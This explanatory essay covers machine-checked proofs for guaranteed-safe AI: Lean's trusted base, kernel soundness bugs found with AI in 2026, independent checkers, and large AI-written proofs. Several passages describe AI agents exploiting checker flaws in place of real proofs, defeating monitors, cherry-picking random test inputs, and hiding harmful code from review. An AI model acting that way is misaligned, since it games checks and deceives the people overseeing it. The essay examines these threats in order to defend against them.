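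Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that security also depends on the hardware that checks the proofs. They mention an attack in which somebody hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a backdoor. Even a flawless checker gives no protection if an attacker controls the chip that runs it. They therefore propose protected manufacturing, sensors that detect tampering, and chips that are easier to inspect.

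Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a system without a safety proof is dangerous. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement has a proof if it is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. They infer from this, and from the fact that computers have a finite number of states, that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

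This is a good reason to want a proof, but failing to find one is weak evidence of a real flaw. If a finite system is safe and the axioms fully describe it, a proof exists, because the proof can go through every state. But a system with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ states, so that proof may be far too long to write down. A proof may also fail because the model is a conservative over-approximation and allows unsafe behaviours that the real system does not have.

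### Safety claims without short certificates

Factoring is an unusually favourable example because a single pair of numbers settles the question. A safety claim is usually a claim that something never happens. One bad input proves that a program can fail, but to prove that none of 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs makes it fail, the author has to find a pattern that covers them all, and there may not be a simple one. Similarly, anyone who knows the trigger for a hidden backdoor can demonstrate that the backdoor exists, but there may be no comparably short proof that a clean system has none.

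Some safety claims have the form "no input of a given size has this easily tested property." Whether every true claim of this form has a proof whose length grows only moderately with the input size is, roughly, the question of whether NP equals coNP. Most computer scientists expect that the answer is no, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, every proof system lacks short proofs for some true safety claims. For programs with unlimited memory, any fixed, consistent set of axioms that a computer can list leaves some true claims of this kind without any proof.

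A long proof can still be usable if a computer checks it. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) describes a search for the smallest networks of comparisons that can sort a list. The search produced a 27 GB log with evidence for about 70 million steps. The researchers treated the log as untrusted, so they built a checker and proved it correct in a proof assistant. The checker used the log to skip the search, which made it several orders of magnitude faster.

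Sometimes a claim that seems to need an enormous proof has a short one. Pollack gives the example of subtracting a number from itself, where the number is a value of the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function. Computing the number first is hopeless, but a short proof that *n* − *n* = 0 for every *n* covers this case. A more capable AI may find many such shortcuts.

People can also refuse to run any system that comes without a certificate, so they do not need certificates for every possible program. Refusing gives a system's author a reason to choose a design that is easy to prove safe. Necula and Lee note that an author can simplify the proof by adding checks during execution, though these slow the program down. Under this policy, people have to reject some safe and useful systems, possibly including many neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful verified programs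 people use will generally not be neural networks.

Estimates from random trials need extra care. If an AI simulates a system a million times with supposedly random inputs and submits a record showing no failures, a checker can confirm every calculation, but the AI may have picked inputs that it knew were harmless. Pollack makes this point about coin tosses, which convince the person who tosses the coin but not somebody who only reads the results. People would therefore need to supply the random numbers themselves for the randomised guarantees that ARIA added to its programme, after the AI has committed to a design.

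No certificate, however long, can prove a claim about the physical world, such as that a real tank loses at least 0.2 units per step. Somebody has to measure the loss, and the proof then uses that figure as an assumption.

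## What a machine-checked proof certifies

When a proof assistant accepts a proof, it establishes a claim of the form

*A*, *D* ⊢ *S*.

A machine-checked proof certifies that the formal statement *S* follows from the axioms *A* by the rules of the logic, where the definitions *D* fix the meaning of the terms in *S*. People can rely on this if the proof checker's kernel has no error that affects the proof, the compiler translated the kernel correctly into machine code, and the hardware ran that code correctly.

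For the water tank, *S* would be the statement that no number exceeds 9 in any sequence *L*₀, *L*₁, *L*₂, … where *L*₀ is at most 7.8 and each later number is obtained from the previous one by applying the controller's rule and a loss between 0.2 and 0.6. Acceptance of the proof confirms that this statement about numbers follows from the axioms, not that a real tank behaves this way.

### The trusted base

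The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for acceptance to have this meaning. It includes the statement and its definitions, which people have to judge for themselves.

A machine-checked proof also relies on axioms. Most mathematics in Lean uses three. *Propext* makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. *Quot.sound* lets a user treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. *Classical.choice* picks an element from any collection that has one, even if nobody can say which. A user can add further axioms, but a single contradictory one, such as 1 = 2, makes every statement provable. Lean also lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, in which case Lean gives a warning and lists the gap as an axiom.

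The rules of the logic have to be consistent, meaning that they allow no proof of a contradiction. In Lean, the standard contradiction is a proposition called False. A proof of False would make every statement provable, so it shows that either the logic or the checker is broken.

The kernel then has to apply those rules correctly. Most of Lean lies outside the kernel, including the large program that turns a user's text into a complete formal proof. Errors in that program can produce bad proofs, but a correct kernel rejects them.

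Lean's official kernel is a C++ program that relies on a runtime system to manage memory and on GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), GMP versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean produce incorrect results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases used version 6.1.2 until the developers replaced it in August 2026.

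The software depends on the operating system and the hardware. Running the check on a second machine protects against a memory fault on the first, but not against tampering with both.

Finally, people have to learn the kernel's result from other software, which can misreport it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a few lines of nonsense as a correct proof of the theorem. The fault was in a text-handling function outside the kernel. Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers fixed it in the next version.

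### Why a checker cannot prove itself consistent

Lean cannot establish its own consistency by proving that it has no proof of False. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that no consistent system can prove its own consistency if it includes ordinary arithmetic and a computer can check its proofs.

Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so numbers can encode them, and checking a proof is a calculation on those numbers. *T* can therefore express the statement Con(*T*), that *T* has no proof of a contradiction. Gödel's argument runs as follows:

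1. Gödel constructed a sentence *G* that is equivalent to "*T* has no proof of *G*."
2. Suppose *T* proved *G*. *T* could confirm by calculation that this proof exists, so it would also prove "*T* has a proof of *G*", which contradicts *G*. So if *T* is consistent, it does not prove *G*.
3. *T* can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself. It therefore proves "if Con(*T*), then *G*."
4. If *T* also proved Con(*T*), it would prove *G*. By step 2, a consistent system does not prove *G*, so it does not prove Con(*T*) either.

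A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence that it is consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including the claim that it is consistent.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also limits what Lean can prove about proof checkers. Suppose Lean could prove, with no further assumptions, that some program accepts only true statements and accepts everything the official kernel accepts. Lean would then have proved its own consistency, which the theorem rules out if Lean is consistent.

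Logicians can still prove *relative consistency*, which means that one system is consistent if another is. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) cites such a proof for the logic of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean. The proof assumes that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, remains consistent when any finite number of inaccessible cardinals is added. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Proofs of this kind usually build a *model*, which interprets every type in Lean as a set and every theorem as a true statement about sets. The model interprets the proposition False as a false statement, so Lean cannot prove it.

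This means relying on set theory instead. Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence that it is consistent, but not a proof. Lean 4 also added features that change its logic, so the earlier proof no longer applies directly.

Gödel's theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a kernel's code follows the rules of its logic. In 2026 the known failures of Lean's kernel came from its code, which people can repair and, with enough work, verify.

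### What AI found in the kernels in 2026

According to Carneiro, nobody ever reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. Lean 4's developers extended the kernel, largely to make it faster, and the new features introduced some bugs. People still found very few until 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says this changed because AI models became very good at finding bugs and people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof.

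The pressure was not limited to Lean. People working with Anthropic's model Claude found proofs of falsehood in Rocq as well.

The recommended tool for checking a Lean proof that may be written to deceive is comparator, which is listed on Lean's package site, Reservoir. A user supplies a trusted file containing the statement, an untrusted file containing the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator can also run nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust.

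The first repair of the summer, on 22 July, fixed a kernel flaw that allowed a proof of False. Patrick Hulin had found the flaw with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparator's users were safe from it. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, where more direct attacks were already possible.

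A more serious case followed three days later, on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one rule is applied repeatedly: halve the number if it is even, and triple it and add 1 if it is odd. The official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

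On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the flaw. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers had a fix within an hour. They released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2. The proof combined two unrelated flaws, one in Lean's kernel and one in nanoda. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda flaw, and it had been fixed a week earlier. Kumar thought this timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

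Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to help the developers search for more flaws. *Lean 4.33.0* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), the notes for the 10 August release, lists one more soundness bug that affected comparator's users and several that did not. OpenAI's internal models then found three more ways to prove False, and the developers fixed these on 21 August.

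The table below shows which checkers these flaws affected. Lean4lean is a checker that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself.

| Repaired | Flaw | Affected | Not affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel error found by Hulin | Official kernel, if hostile code ran in its process | Comparator |
| 28 July | Kernel error behind the Collatz "disproof" | Official kernel, comparator, lean4lean | Nanoda, though older versions had a separate flaw |
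| 21 August | Kernel error in reusing earlier results | Official kernel | Nanoda |
| 21 August | Kernel error in recognising propositions | Official kernel, nanoda | Lean4lean, probably |
| 21 August | Memory error in Lean's runtime | Official kernel | Nanoda and others that do not use this runtime |

The official kernel's developers have said only that they believe lean4lean did not have the error in recognising propositions.

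The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that triggering the three August flaws required deliberately constructed input. The flaws posed little risk to mathematicians checking their own work, but they matter for proofs from an untrusted source, which guaranteed-safe AI depends on.

The developers also added defences against flaws they had not yet found. The kernel now rechecks some of the rules it generates and limits the size of the numbers it will compute. Some users suggested restricting the programming features that let an author send unusual input directly to the kernel. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could get around the restriction by writing the proof file themselves.

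### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one in 10,000 faulty proofs. If their failures are independent, both accept a given faulty proof with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or one in 100 million. But if the second checker fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, the probability is 10⁻⁴ × 0.1, or one in 100,000, which is a thousand times higher.

Checkers can share flaws because one copies another or because two programmers make the same mistake. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, part of a public site that tests Lean checkers, describes lean4lean as derived from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation". This is why lean4lean had the Collatz flaw. Nanoda is a separate implementation, but it accepted the false proof that exploited the error in recognising propositions.

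The Collatz case weakens the argument in a different way, because its two flaws were unrelated. The calculation above describes faulty proofs that arise by accident, whereas a hostile author searches for one proof that gets past both checkers. If an AI system needs ten days to find a usable flaw in each checker, it needs about twenty days for both, plus time to combine them. A second checker therefore adds to the attacker's work, but does not make a faulty proof thousands of times less likely to pass, as it can when errors are accidental.

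Lawrence Paulson doubts that second checkers are worth the effort. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compares storing complete proofs for such checkers to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work either.

Later evidence is more favourable to second checkers. Nanoda caught every error from Selsam's first search and both false proofs that an OpenAI agent built on the error in reusing earlier results. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would also have rejected the Collatz "disproof". De Moura therefore still recommends independent checkers, as long as people keep them all up to date.

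Paulson would rather make kernels smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for *inductive types*, which are data types, such as lists and trees, built up from simpler parts. The Collatz flaw was in the code for these rules. In HOL Light and Isabelle, developers construct such types outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the construction cannot create a false theorem. This takes much more work and does not remove all risk, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

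Public tests help keep old flaws from returning. Lean4lean and nanoda both reject all 97 invalid proofs in Lean Kernel Arena's tests. Lean4lean also fails to accept 7 of the 150 valid proofs, and nanoda fails to accept 2, according to the arena's *Checker "nanoda"*. Wrongly rejecting a valid proof is inconvenient but safe. These results provide little evidence about flaws that nobody has yet thought to test for.

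### Checkers with proofs of their own

A proof that a checker is sound covers flaws nobody has thought of. Carneiro started lean4lean partly to produce such a proof. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and the attempt to verify it had already exposed one soundness bug in Lean's kernel. But in July 2026 the verification did not yet cover inductive types, so it had not revealed the Collatz flaw. De Moura thinks that verifying inductive types would have revealed it.

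Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, tried a different approach at the end of July by having Claude build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. This would provide evidence for each proof the checker accepted, though it would not show that the checker was always right. The checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

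Breitner then supervised Claude in writing con-leche and a proof of its consistency. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) calls it the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and proved consistent. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. It assumes that the set theory is consistent, so it does not conflict with Gödel's theorem. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads, and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel. In November 2026 people used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers.

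The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, so a flaw in that kernel could have let an error in con-leche go undetected. Nanoda and lean4lean also accept the con-leche test case in the arena, which makes this less likely.

The theorem also does not cover the compiler and runtime that con-leche needs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime, and de Moura thinks the two versions are very unlikely to share a compiler or runtime bug. Lean 4.35.0 includes a command that runs a proof through the official kernel and four others, including con-leche and con-ron.

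De Moura says the present way of running external checkers does not scale to developments with millions of lines. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million, and one recent project has more than 50 million. People with very large AI-written proofs may therefore have to rely on fewer checkers until the tools improve.

### Buzzard's tests

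Mathematicians now receive far more AI-written Lean code than they have checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions for such code: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the expected axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts it. Buzzard had no reason to think that OpenAI's code would fail these tests, but noted that nobody had yet applied them to it systematically.

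Compiling a proof can be hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard first put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling unknown Lean code can run harmful programs. The computer soon ran out of memory, and Buzzard declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, on which the code compiled.

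A user can have Lean list every axiom a theorem depends on. The list exposes a missing proof or an extra axiom, but not a flaw in the kernel. Red Hat Bugzilla (2026) describes a flaw in Rocq, since repaired, that allowed a proof of False while Rocq's own report showed no axioms. The second kernel is meant to catch such errors.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to 26 Lean files behind the website's own claims. Six kernels accepted all 26, although thirteen of the site's descriptions claimed more than the files proved. Under the newest version of Lean, two files no longer compiled, and eight theorems in the others depended on the axiom Classical.choice, which the site had not mentioned. In the example the site explains, the new version of Lean had found a different proof of a routine fact, though the file and the theorem's meaning were unchanged. People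 who rely on a certificate therefore need to record which version of Lean and which libraries they used, and repeat the tests when they upgrade.

### The regress objection

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea of program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read its proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. Formal proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this. If a machine checks them instead, people have to trust the machine's software, and a proof that this software is correct would need its own checker, so people always end up trusting some checker without proof.

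AI makes the objection harder to dismiss because it writes proofs millions of lines long that nobody will read, and it can also attack the checker. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* argues that if developers reward AI agents for getting past a flawed checker, the agents will learn to exploit the flaws. A model that had learned to defeat both the kernel and the systems monitoring it could probably deceive many people too. As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to. This is reassuring about current agents, but they have had both the ability and the opportunity for only a short time.

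One reply to DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis is Pollack's advice to read the checker instead of the proofs. The same checker serves every proof, so many people have a reason to read it, attack it and write alternatives. By December 2026 the arena had 36 checkers. This kind of public scrutiny exposed the flaws of that summer, and the developers repaired the Collatz flaw the day they received the report. After a repair, people can recheck old proofs with the new version.

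The chain of checkers must still end at things people trust without a formal proof, such as the consistency of set theory and the reliability of their computers. There are few of these, and mathematicians and engineers already rely on them for other purposes.

The reply is weaker for specifications and world models. Thousands of people use Lean's kernel, but the specification for a particular power grid may have only a handful of readers. If an AI wrote it, those few readers have to provide the scrutiny that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis thought required a whole community.

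## What AI systems can now prove

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By November 2026, AI systems were writing proofs millions of lines long for both research mathematics and the compiled code of widely used software.

These results involve three tasks. An AI may prove a statement it is given, write a program and prove that the program meets a given specification, or choose the statement or specification. Guaranteed-safe AI would use AI for all three. A proof checker cannot check whether a statement was the right one to prove, so it matters for each result who chose the statement.

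### How a proving system works

A proving system works in a loop with a proof assistant. Suppose the goal is to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 = 3².

1. The AI proposes induction, which means proving the claim for *n* = 0 and then proving that if it holds for any *n*, it also holds for *n* + 1.
2. Lean accepts this step and returns two smaller goals. The case *n* = 0 is immediate, because adding up no numbers gives 0.
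3. For the remaining goal, the next odd number is 2*n* + 1, so the AI has to show that *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². It proposes a command for routine algebra, and Lean reports that no goals remain.

If a step fails, the proof checker Lean returns an error message and the AI tries another. The software researcher Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof they produce. A system can also search for a proof by trying many steps at each point and following up the promising ones.

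The checker's verdicts are useful for training too. AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each proof that Lean accepted, so nobody had to mark its work. (An AI trained in this way may also learn to exploit a badly written statement.)

For a longer proof, the AI splits the goal into *lemmas*, which are intermediate statements. It shows that the goal follows from the lemmas, then treats each lemma as a new goal and splits it again if necessary.

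### From contest problems to research

People had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean for AlphaProof, which needed up to three days to solve some of them. A year later, Harmonic's system Aristotle reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad problems, also with proofs in Lean. Logical Intelligence's Aleph has since solved 99.4% of PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university contest. All these systems proved statements that people had chosen.

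AI also moved on to research problems. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the formal methods company Galois, reports that AI-assisted systems helped solve several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Other systems translated Fields Medal-winning proofs into Lean, filling in the gaps automatically.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof takes 129 pages and relies on a large body of earlier work. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard started a project to formalize it in Lean, which people expected to take years.

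Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced that Claude had formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days. The formal proof has about 13 million lines, or 100,000 for each page of Wiles's paper. It is this long partly because Lean requires every step to be written out, and partly because Claude had to prove many earlier results that Mathlib lacked.

Claude followed a known argument, a simplified version of Wiles's proof. In outline, a counterexample to the theorem would produce an unusual elliptic curve, called the Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that this curve corresponds to a modular form, a kind of highly symmetric function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then implies that there is a modular form of a particular type. No forms of that type exist, so there is no counterexample.

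Claude's first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from these attempts.

The project succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform designed by the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a shared graph of theorem statements. An agent can prove a statement from several simpler ones, which become new entries for other agents to work on. The graph showed dozens of agents what to do next, even when an agent had lost track of what it was doing. Each statement also had a description in ordinary language, so agents could search for results already proved. The run used about six billion output tokens (the units of text that a model writes), or about 200,000 for each theorem in the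 final proof.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the run began on 7 August 2026, and that the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They often overestimated how long a step would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an argument by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. They proved the last open statement late on 17 August, and the theorem followed within seconds.

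People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and sometimes suggested priorities, but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics during the run. The agents did adapt 106 files from earlier human-led projects, including Buzzard's.

The agents therefore chose nearly all of the 29,511 theorems in the final proof. Before working on a statement, they usually had other agents check that it was true, which caught several false ones. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to use the lemma.

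Mistakes like this could slow the project down but could not make the final theorem false, because Lean still had to accept a proof of every lemma. A mistake in a specification or world model is more serious, because those are part of the statement being proved.

Prove2Me's "Proved" label was not a complete check, because the platform checked each proof separately. If one agent proves *A* by assuming *B* and another proves *B* by assuming *A*, both proofs are valid, but neither *A* nor *B* has been established. One of the Claude agents warned the team that night that the theorem was only "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team recompiled every proof, then built them all as a single project that also derived Mathlib's own statement of the theorem. Comparator and nanoda, the checking tools described earlier, accepted the result.

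The proof is hard to reuse. According to Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic published, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of lines elsewhere in the project. Many of the famous theorems appear only in the special cases this argument needs. Moving the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed about a quarter of the proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repairs. The 2005 formalization of the four-colour theorem took about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Claude's proof is more than 200 times as long, but the duplication makes line counts a poor measure of how much mathematics it contains.

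Smaller projects need far less computing. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem did not require a new argument, but by the autumn of 2026 other AI systems were producing new mathematics, including OpenAI's October papers and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis mentioned earlier. Riemann had stated the hypothesis in the nineteenth century, so here too the AI proved a statement that people had chosen.

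### No crashes in 123 libraries

Progress in verifying software was just as fast. VeriBench, an early benchmark described in the newsletter *can we secure ai with formal methods*, has 113 problems, mostly small. For each one, a model receives a Python program or a description of it and must write the Lean program, tests, correctness theorems and proofs. The benchmark therefore covers all three tasks, including choosing the statement. The leading models of the time did poorly on it.

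Soon after Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025, an engineer at Galois found it surprisingly good at proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code could complete many complex steps alone but still needed a human "project manager". A blockchain team's estimate gives a rough measure of the change since then. In July 2025, it took the team four person-weeks to prove by hand that any transaction their system accepts can pay its fees. A year later, category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* estimated that agents could cut this to less than one week, though the team had not repeated the work to check.

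The largest software project so far came in October 2026, when Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to verify code from 123 open-source libraries. They reported the work in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Each library comes with short test programs, or entry points, that pass an input to its code.

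Claude turned these tests into proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property:

for every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it should not, and attackers can often exploit such errors. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code and expects always to hold. The proofs cover every possible input, while OSS-Fuzz can run only a tiny fraction of them. Because the proofs are about compiled code, people do not have to trust the compiler.

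Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports 180 million lines of proofs, or about 750,000 per entry point. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports a billion lines of Rocq, but may be counting something different.

While trying to prove programs safe, Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. If some input makes a program crash, no valid proof of its safety exists, and the place where the attempt gets stuck can lead to the fault. In some cases Claude had to repair the code before it could prove anything about it.

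The guarantee covers 239 entry points, which may not reach every part of a library, and applies only to single-threaded programs. It also assumes a model of a processor that runs Linux and uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Most servers and phones use other kinds of processor, and the proofs do not cover their machine code.

A program can also misbehave without crashing. A login function that accepted every password would pass this test. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such a fault a logic bug, meaning that the software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. The paper notes that these bugs rarely cause failures that automated tools detect.

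Anthropic compares the project with seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. The comparison makes Claude's work look somewhat more impressive than it is, because seL4's proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much stronger than showing that it does not crash. But Claude did not need a separate specification for each library, since the same property applies to all of them, and the test programs already existed.

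### Signal's encryption

In November 2026, a Google DeepMind project proved security properties of libsignal, the main code library of the messaging app Signal (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). These include forward secrecy, which keeps past messages safe if somebody later steals a key, and post-compromise security, which restores protection after an attacker has had temporary access to a device.

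*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) describes how researchers and AI models together translated Signal's security goals into Lean. Human experts reviewed every specification. Agents then worked on the proofs without supervision, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

The proofs came to about 6.5 million lines, which nobody needs to read if the kernel is sound. People do need to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor executes machine code. That is still a lot to read carefully.

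The agents also picked out about 1% of the code for people to recheck. This saves time when the agents are honest, but it would protect little against a hostile AI, which could leave harmful code out of the selection. The experts reviewed all of the specifications, so their review does not have this weakness.

The team also tested its method by putting two old bugs back into a copy of the code. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the system proved in both cases that the altered version was insecure. This is much better evidence than a failure to find a security proof, and it shows that the specifications were strong enough to rule out those two bugs.

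EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging rather than all of libsignal. They leave out group chats, the phone apps and key generation. They also assume that the underlying cryptographic methods are secure. The project took four weeks and a lot of computing, and Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" before the approach could cover all the world's software.

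### When AI also writes the code

In other projects, people have kept control of the specification while agents did most of the proving. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes 22 theorems about parts of a widely used data-compression library, which agents proved over 1,595 sessions. People had to approve any change to the models or specifications. The work exposed a case with empty input in which the C language does not define what the program should do.

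*Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for hardware. To save time, modern processors carry out some instructions before earlier ones have finished. The theorem shows that such a design, with any number of cores, never behaves in a way that a simpler, in-order description forbids. The in-order description is therefore an over-approximation of the faster design. AI agents wrote most of the proof and helped build the hardware modules. The researchers then reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand.

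Those agents also found a mistake in a specification. They produced examples of behaviour that the description of the faster design allowed but the in-order description ruled out, and they proposed the right correction. They could do this because they had two descriptions to compare.

An AI agent has done the most without human help on a smaller project, an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of a 32-bit RISC-V processor. People supplied the requirements, and the agent wrote the formal specifications, the program and the proofs in Rocq. It then converted the verified parts into C++ and connected them to the rest of the software. The job took less than 30 minutes and produced 1,859 lines of Rocq and 2,848 lines of C++.

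Here the AI wrote the specification, the program and the proof, so the proof alone provides less assurance. If the AI misread the RISC-V manual when it wrote the specification, it could have repeated the mistake in the program and proved that the two agreed. The interpreter passed 265 tests, which is some evidence against this, but a language model also wrote those tests and might have made the same mistake.

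The table shows how people and AI divided the work in each project.

| Project | Who chose the statement | Who wrote the code | Who wrote the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems, 2024 | People | No code involved | AI |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | People; AI chose the lemmas | No code involved | AI, adapting some human work |
| 123 libraries | One no-crash property, applied to existing tests | People, with some repairs by AI | AI |
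| Signal | People and AI, with expert review | People | AI |
| Data-compression library | People had the final say | People | AI |
| Multiprocessor | People, with help from AI | People and AI | Mostly AI |
| RISC-V interpreter | AI, from people's requirements | AI | AI |

The evidence is strongest that AI can prove a statement it is given. AI has also written verified code for jobs with clear requirements, such as the interpreter. There is much less evidence that it can choose the right statement to prove without human review. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus of the verification company Runtime Verification conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models.

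### What carries over to physical and social systems

None of these projects proved anything about a power grid, a disease outbreak or the behaviour of a neural network. Part of the skill should still carry over, because once people have a mathematical model of a grid and a precise safety requirement, proving that the model meets the requirement is a mathematical task. An AI that can prove Fermat's Last Theorem may well find invariants and barrier functions that people would miss, although a large grid could still require more computation than is practical.

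Building the model is harder to carry over to the grid. A processor has a published manual, and its manufacturer tries to make every chip behave as the manual describes. The grid's equipment has manuals too, but no manual describes how its customers or the weather will behave. Even in software, the proofs do not cover physical effects. The Signal proofs, for example, do not cover attacks that measure how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses, because the model of the processor does not include timing or power use.

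Choosing the specification is also harder. Almost everyone agrees that a program should not crash, and the same definition of a crash works for thousands of programs, but there is no comparable definition of harm to a city.

The training method that made AI good at proofs depends on fast, reliable feedback. The proof checker Lean can reject a bad step in seconds, and an AI can learn from millions of these rejections. A model of a power grid, however, may fit all the available data for years even though it leaves out a rare kind of failure. Simulations provide faster feedback, but they are models themselves and may leave out the same failure.

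The multiprocessor project suggests one way AI could still help. If two teams model a grid independently, agents could search for situations where the models disagree, and engineers could then take measurements on the grid to see which one is right. This would not reveal a mistake that both teams had made.

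## How AI-written specifications depart from what people meant

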